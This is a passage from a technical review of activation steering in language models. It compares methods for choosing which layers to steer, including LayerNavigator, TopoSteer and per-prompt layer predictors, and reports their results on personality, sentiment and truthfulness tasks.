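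The gap between layers is better evidence than the ten exceptional cases, because it also appears where both methods succeed. For the past tense in the instruction-tuned Llama, steering worked best at about layer 14, while the answer first became readable with the lens at layer 24. Across the combinations where Nadaf could measure both layers, the median gap was 12 layers. Using the lens to choose a layer would therefore have placed the steering much too late.

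### Fixed words and computed answers

Billa and Nadaf both studied short factual answers, so answer length cannot explain why Billa found the best layers late and Nadaf found them early. But Billa's vector should produce "9" for every prompt, while Nadaf's vector for capitals has to produce Paris for France and Rome for Italy. A fixed bonus for certain tokens can't do that, so later blocks have to combine Nadaf's vector with the prompt.

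Results from several studies fit this distinction:

| Study | Desired output | Best relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Billa, Gemma-2-2B | One fixed token | 0.85–0.92 |
| Sadeghi and Becker, sentiment | A next word from a fixed list | 0.50–0.88 |
| Wang and colleagues | An emotion in free text | 0.48–0.74 |
| Nadaf, averages over tasks | A short answer that depends on the prompt | 0.36–0.51 |
| Sadeghi and Becker, truthfulness | The true answer to each question | 0.31–0.44 |

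Steering tends to work best at earlier layers when the right words depend more on the prompt. Emotion in free text is an intermediate case, perhaps because a joyful answer uses typical words but must still respond to the question. The Llama 2 sweeps by Panickssery and colleagues also fit this pattern. They scored a single token, the letter of a multiple-choice answer, but the letter that showed the behavior changed from question to question, and steering worked best about 40% of the way through the model.

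Differences in steering strength probably also explain part of the conflict. Billa added each vector at its natural length, while Nadaf tried strengths from 0.5 to 5 and kept the best. A vector added at its natural length can be too weak at early layers, as in the function-vector experiment in Qwen and Llama. Some of Billa's middle layers might have worked at a higher strength.

Sadeghi and Becker's sweep comes closest to isolating the effect of the task, because they steered the same models with the same kind of vector for both truthfulness and sentiment. In Llama, the effect on truthfulness peaked at layer 10 and had almost vanished by layer 20, where the effect on sentiment was close to its maximum. But the best layer also depends on the model. With identical prompts and word lists for sentiment, the effect in Qwen was still rising at the deepest layer tested, while in Gemma it peaked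 halfway through the network and then fell by about 40%.

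## Can a good layer be chosen without testing every one?

A sweep is practical when a researcher steers one layer at a time. *DimSteer* (2026), which describes a writing tool with automatically discovered controls for style, used a small sweep to choose a layer of Qwen3.5-4B. The developers tried six layers with four prompts and three style directions, and a second model judged the texts from each of the 72 combinations. No layer was best for every prompt and direction. Layers 18 to 24 gave the most reliable results, so the developers chose layer 21.

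Steering several layers at once makes testing much more expensive. The number of ways to choose K of L layers is

L! / (K! · (L − K)!)

A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of layers, 4,960 sets of three and 201,376 sets of five. With 200 test questions and only one intervention strength, testing each layer on its own takes 6,400 runs, and testing every set of three takes 992,000.

Some methods use less compute because they need no steered runs. They score each layer from the activations that researchers have already recorded to compute the steering vectors, then select the K highest-scoring layers. But they assume that the score predicts the effect of steering, and that the K best individual layers also form the best set.

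### Separation plus consistency

The best-known score of this kind comes from Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*. It adds two terms,

S_l = D_l + C_l

where D_l is discriminability and C_l is consistency. Discriminability measures how well the steering direction separates the examples with the behavior from those without it:

D_l = B / (B + W)

Here B measures the distance between the two groups' means along the steering direction, and W measures the variation within the groups. Consistency is the average cosine similarity between the steering vector v_l and the difference δ_i for each pair of examples:

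C_l = (1/N) · Σ cos(δ_i, v_l)

It is 1 if all the differences point the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that activations had only one entry and that three pairs gave these states at two layers:

| Quantity | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| States with the behavior | 4, 5, 6 | 2, 5, 8 |
| States without it | 1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 5 |
| Difference in every pair | 3 | 3 |
| Discriminability | 0.77 | 0.27 |
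| Consistency | 1 | 1 |

LayerNavigator ranks layer A above layer B. At both layers, adding 3 to each state without the behavior gives its paired state with the behavior, so the vector is equally accurate. But if later blocks respond only to states above 3.5, steering works for all three examples at layer A and fails for one at layer B, where the steered state is −1 + 3 = 2. If later blocks instead respond to how much the state changes for each question, layer B's low discriminability does no harm.

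*Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models* (Le and Le, 2026) compared the layer LayerNavigator chose with the best layer found by testing them all, using yes-or-no questions about personality traits such as conscientiousness. When the steering vector was a difference of means, the choice was within two layers of the best one in eight of nine combinations of model and trait, and 23 layers away in the ninth. The choice was less reliable for some other kinds of vector. In Qwen3-14B, it was off by 7 to 16 layers when the vector was the main direction of variation in the activations. Rewording the examples while preserving their meaning usually moved the choice farther from the best layer.

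Separation alone has also predicted the best layer in some tests. Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Predictable Steering*, report that a similar index, d′, reliably identified it for five sets of multiple-choice questions in Gemma-2-9B-IT. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) sets a threshold for separation instead of ranking layers by it. It steers every layer where the steering vector classifies its own training examples with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) above 0.7, so nobody has to choose the number of layers in advance. That rule could select much of the network, because concepts are often easy to classify at nearly every layer, as Billa's probes showed.

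### Scoring the spread of the differences

TopoSteer, from Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, looks at how far apart the differences are. It treats each δ_i as a point and connects all the points with the shortest possible network of straight lines, called a minimum spanning tree. The score is the total length of the lines:

s_l = Σ (length of each line in the tree)

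The full method first standardizes every coordinate of the activations, so that coordinates with large values don't dominate. Leaving out that step, here is an example with three pairs at two layers:

| Quantity | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Differences | (2, −0.1), (2, 0), (2, 0.1) | (1, 0), (3, 0), (5, 0) |
| Mean difference | (2, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Consistency | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Tree length | 0.2 | 4.0 |

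Consistency hardly distinguishes the layers because it ignores the length of each difference. TopoSteer strongly prefers layer B, where the differences vary more.

It isn't obvious why a wide spread should help. Steering adds one vector to every example, and that vector fits best when all the differences are the same. The points then coincide and the tree has length zero, the lowest possible score. The score also doesn't depend on the mean difference, which is the vector the researcher will add. For example, the differences (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 0) give the same tree length as layer B, but their mean is zero, so steering with it would do nothing.

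Standardization partly changes this, but in an unhelpful direction. Nguyen and colleagues prove that greater separation between the two groups makes the standardized tree shorter, all else equal. They also prove that more variation within the groups raises the TopoSteer score and lowers discriminability. These results explain why the two methods can rank layers in opposite orders, but not why the layer with the longer tree should be better to steer.

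The score could still work for an indirect reason. In these experiments, the two texts in a pair differ only in the answer, Yes or No. At the first layer of Llama-8B, the differences formed two tight clusters, one for questions where Yes fits the trait and one for questions where No does. The clusters grew wider with depth. A wide spread may indicate that the model has begun to combine the answer with the content of the question, which it must do before a direction can represent the trait. If so, a fixed late layer might work about as well and would be a useful baseline.

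### How much better than a random layer?

Nguyen and colleagues tested the scores on six personality traits in five models, with 100 held-out questions per trait. These are the average probabilities, in percent, of the answer that fits the trait when one layer is steered. The last column is a variant of TopoSteer that first scales every difference to length 1:

| Model | Unsteered | Random layer | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, unit length |
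|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.73 | 70.46 | 73.79 | 72.79 | 72.79 |
| Llama-8B | 77.62 | 80.04 | 81.26 | 83.44 | 82.70 |
| Qwen-3B | 64.26 | 63.88 | 64.30 | 64.86 | 71.77 |
| Qwen-7B | 85.24 | 85.58 | 85.60 | 85.84 | 85.72 |
| Qwen-32B | 82.68 | 83.10 | 83.42 | 83.24 | 83.23 |

LayerNavigator and standard TopoSteer both beat a random layer in every model, but only by 1.1 and 1.4 points on average. Within each of Qwen-7B and Qwen-32B, the steered results differ by at most 0.4 points, too little to rank the methods with 600 questions.

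Nguyen and colleagues report 15 comparisons over one, two and three layers. Taking the better of its two variants in each comparison, TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in ten, tied in one and lost in four. The unit-length variant alone had the same record, while the standard variant won seven, tied one and lost seven.

The theory behind TopoSteer does not easily explain why the unit-length variant succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues argue that LayerNavigator goes wrong by ignoring how much the differences vary in length, but the unit-length variant ignores this too. In the example above, all three differences at layer B become (1, 0), so its tree length falls to zero, while layer A still has a tree length of about 0.1, and the ranking reverses. The variant gives high scores to layers where the differences point in many directions, so it measures almost the opposite of LayerNavigator's consistency.

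Most of the unit-length variant's advantage comes from Qwen-3B. To steer conscientiousness at three layers of that model, LayerNavigator chose layers 21 to 23 and reached 51.58%, while the unit-length variant chose layers 33 to 35, at the end of the network, and reached 84.86%. A poor choice of layers can therefore lower the result by 33 percentage points. The gap also fits the idea that the score works partly by favoring late layers.

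Random choice sometimes beat the selection methods. When the researchers steered three layers of Qwen-32B, random layers reached 82.94% and LayerNavigator's layers reached 81.75%. Random layers also beat standard TopoSteer in Qwen-3B with two or three layers. Discriminability alone did worse than random choice in ten of the 15 comparisons, although d′ had good results in Gemma. A layer score that has only beaten the unsteered model may therefore be no better than random choice, since a random layer often beats the unsteered model too.

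In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) also steered six traits in Llama-8B. Their averages for the unsteered model and LayerNavigator are within 0.1 points of those in the table. Steering at the best single layer for each trait, chosen with hindsight from the test results, gave an average of 85.3%, which is 7.7 points above the unsteered model. A random layer achieved about 31% of this gain, LayerNavigator 47% and TopoSteer 76%. Choosing the best layer from the test results makes it look slightly better than it is, so the true shares may be a little higher.

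Nguyen and colleagues measured how much time these scores save by comparing standard TopoSteer with Nelwan and Wicaksono's method, which steers every layer on labeled questions and learns from the results. Averaged over the five models, selecting layers and evaluating all six traits took 8.4 minutes with TopoSteer and 15.9 minutes with the trained method. The trained method also reached a higher average probability (81.25% against 78.90%). For short answers like these, testing every layer takes so little time that there is little reason to skip it. The time saved would matter more for long texts that another model has to grade.

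### One layer or several?

Steering more layers usually strengthens the effect, but it also changes which selection method looks best. These are the averages for Llama-8B with the full vector added at every chosen layer. The first three rows come from Nguyen and colleagues and the last from Nelwan and Wicaksono:

| Choice of layers | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.0 | 83.8 | 85.8 |
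| LayerNavigator | 81.3 | 84.9 | 86.4 |
| TopoSteer | 83.4 | 84.3 | 85.9 |
| Largest average effects, with hindsight | 85.3 | 86.4 | 82.0 |

With three layers, the differences between random choice and the two scores almost disappeared. The three layers with the largest individual effects did worst of all, even though they were chosen with hindsight, because their combined effect was too strong. Much of the damage was on questions that the model had already answered correctly with a probability of at least 99%. Randomly chosen layers avoided this, probably because many had weaker effects.

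Adding a layer therefore also increases the total strength, and a fair comparison has to adjust for that, as with single layers. Nelwan and Wicaksono tested a second schedule that divides each push by √K. This would keep the length of the summed vectors constant if the vectors at the K chosen layers were perpendicular. But the vectors at the most effective middle layers point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.65 in Llama, so their effects add up more than the formula assumes.

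Layers with such similar vectors can often replace one another. For each question, Nelwan and Wicaksono tried all 4,960 sets of three layers and found the set that most increased the probability of the right answer. They compared it with the three layers that had the largest individual effects on that question, which take only 32 steered runs to find. On average, the full search was better by at most about 2.6 points in any test configuration, and usually by less than one. Testing the layers individually therefore found sets that worked nearly as well without trying every combination, at least when the researchers could choose a new set for each question.

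Individual effects were less reliable for choosing a fixed set of layers. The three layers with the largest average effects were the best fixed set in only 10 of 24 configurations.

Nguyen and colleagues tried choosing layers one at a time, recomputing the scores and vectors after each addition, because intervening at one layer changes the activations that later layers receive. This did not generally improve on choosing them all at once. With standard TopoSteer, the result was lower in eight of ten comparisons, and with LayerNavigator it was lower in four and higher in six.

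### A different layer for each prompt

Every method so far, except Nelwan and Wicaksono's search, chooses the same layers for all prompts. Gadgil and colleagues used the small model they constructed, described earlier, to show that different inputs can require steering at different layers. They also measured this in two real models, using 13 sets of multiple-choice questions. On average, the best layer for a question was 3.8 layers from the best fixed layer in Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, and 6.5 layers from it in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, which has 40. Using the best layer for each question would have raised steerability, the slope of the response to steering strength, by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen.

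These gains are upper limits because they rely on hindsight. Picking the best of 32 or 40 results inflates the gain through luck, as in an ordinary sweep, and here the choice also uses the correct answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that steering at three layers has these effects on the score of the desired answer:

| Layer | Desired answer is A | Desired answer is B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
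| 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| 25 | −2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Best layer for each question | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Choosing the best layer for each input in hindsight doubles the effect of the best fixed layer. But steering at layers 20 and 25 only makes the model favor one letter, without promoting the behavior, and choosing between these layers requires knowing the right answer in advance.

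To find out how much of the gain was achievable, Gadgil and colleagues trained a small network to predict the best layer from the prompt. An existing text encoder turned each prompt into a vector, and the network learned from 40% of the questions which layer had worked best. On held-out questions, it gave these results:

| Model and steering method | Fixed layer | Predicted layer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
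| Llama, difference of means | 1.259 | 1.502 | 19% |
| Llama, vector computed for each prompt | 2.098 | 2.363 | 13% |
| Qwen, difference of means | 1.493 | 1.675 | 12% |
| Qwen, vector computed for each prompt | 1.888 | 2.071 | 10% |

With a difference-of-means vector, the predictor achieved roughly a third of the gain from choosing the layer in hindsight in Llama, and roughly a seventh in Qwen. Changing the vector helped more than changing the layer. In Llama, computing a separate vector for each prompt raised steerability by 67% at a fixed layer.

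The predicted layers also outperformed the fixed one when the researchers added text to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. The improvement was 12% to 47% with a difference of means, even though the network had not been trained on such prompts.

In longer answers, the benefits varied. For safety in Llama, steerability with a difference of means rose from −0.045 to 0.857. The first score means that the fixed layer had no useful effect. For truthfulness, steerability rose from 0.715 to 0.830, but the paper lists the same two scores for Qwen, which looks like a copying error.

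This approach still requires a sweep. To label the training questions, Gadgil and colleagues had to steer at every layer on each question. With 400 questions, 32 layers and six nonzero strengths, that takes 76,800 runs per behavior. Choosing a fixed layer from the same sweep takes just as many runs, so the predictor is a way to make better use of the sweep.

### Predicting the answer instead of the layer

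Nelwan and Wicaksono extended the method to several layers per prompt and tested whether the improvement came from the choice of layer. Their network ranks all 32 layers by predicted individual effect, and they steer the top three. They tested it on Llama-8B and Aya-Expanse-8B, with 200 training questions per trait.

For the control, they trained a simple classifier to predict from the same prompt vector whether Yes or No was the answer that fits the trait. It was wrong in only 3.4% of the test evaluations. They then selected two fixed sets of three layers on the training questions, one for each predicted answer. This control knows nothing about a prompt except the likely answer. The table gives the average rise in the probability of the right answer, in percentage points, for questions where the unsteered probability was below 99%:

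| Choice of three layers | Llama | Aya |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNavigator | 20.1 | 0.6 |
| Best fixed set on the training questions | 25.4 | 15.9 |
| Ranking predicted for each prompt | 30.3 | 15.3 |
| Two fixed sets, one per predicted answer | 30.1 | 20.8 |
| Best set for each question, with hindsight | 32.5 | 21.7 |

The control matched the predicted ranking in Llama and did much better in Aya. Across both strength schedules, the predicted ranking outperformed the control in four of 12 configurations in Llama and in none of 12 in Aya. Most of the benefit of adapting the layers to the prompt therefore came from predicting the answer.

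The exhaustive search for the two fixed sets took 155 times as many runs as training the ranker. With equal numbers of runs, the control still won all 12 comparisons in Aya but lost eight of 12 in Llama. The predicted ranking is therefore efficient in Llama when few runs are possible, even if it captures little about individual prompts beyond their answers.

Nelwan and Wicaksono also tested each question with the best set of layers from a different question that had the same answer. The question's own best set worked better in all 12 configurations tested, which they offer as evidence that the layers matter for individual prompts. But that set was already the best of all 4,960 in an exhaustive search on the same question, so no other set could have beaten it.

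If a simple classifier can predict the right answer from the prompt, a system could give that answer without steering, which is a problem for the benchmark as well as the method. Steering is meant to change behavior where no such shortcut exists, such as in a long conversation. Gadgil and colleagues' multiple-choice results could have the same weakness, because their predictor also reads the prompt and might learn which letter is correct. Running the same control on their data would show how much of the improvement remains.

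A predictor would save the most work if it could choose layers for a behavior that nobody has tested layer by layer. Nelwan and Wicaksono tried this by training the ranker on five traits and testing it on the sixth. In Llama, it kept a median of 88% of the gain from training on the trait itself. It beat LayerNavigator in nine of 12 configurations in Llama and eight of 12 in Aya. But all six traits use the same yes-or-no format, so the experiment does not test whether the ranker can choose layers for free text.
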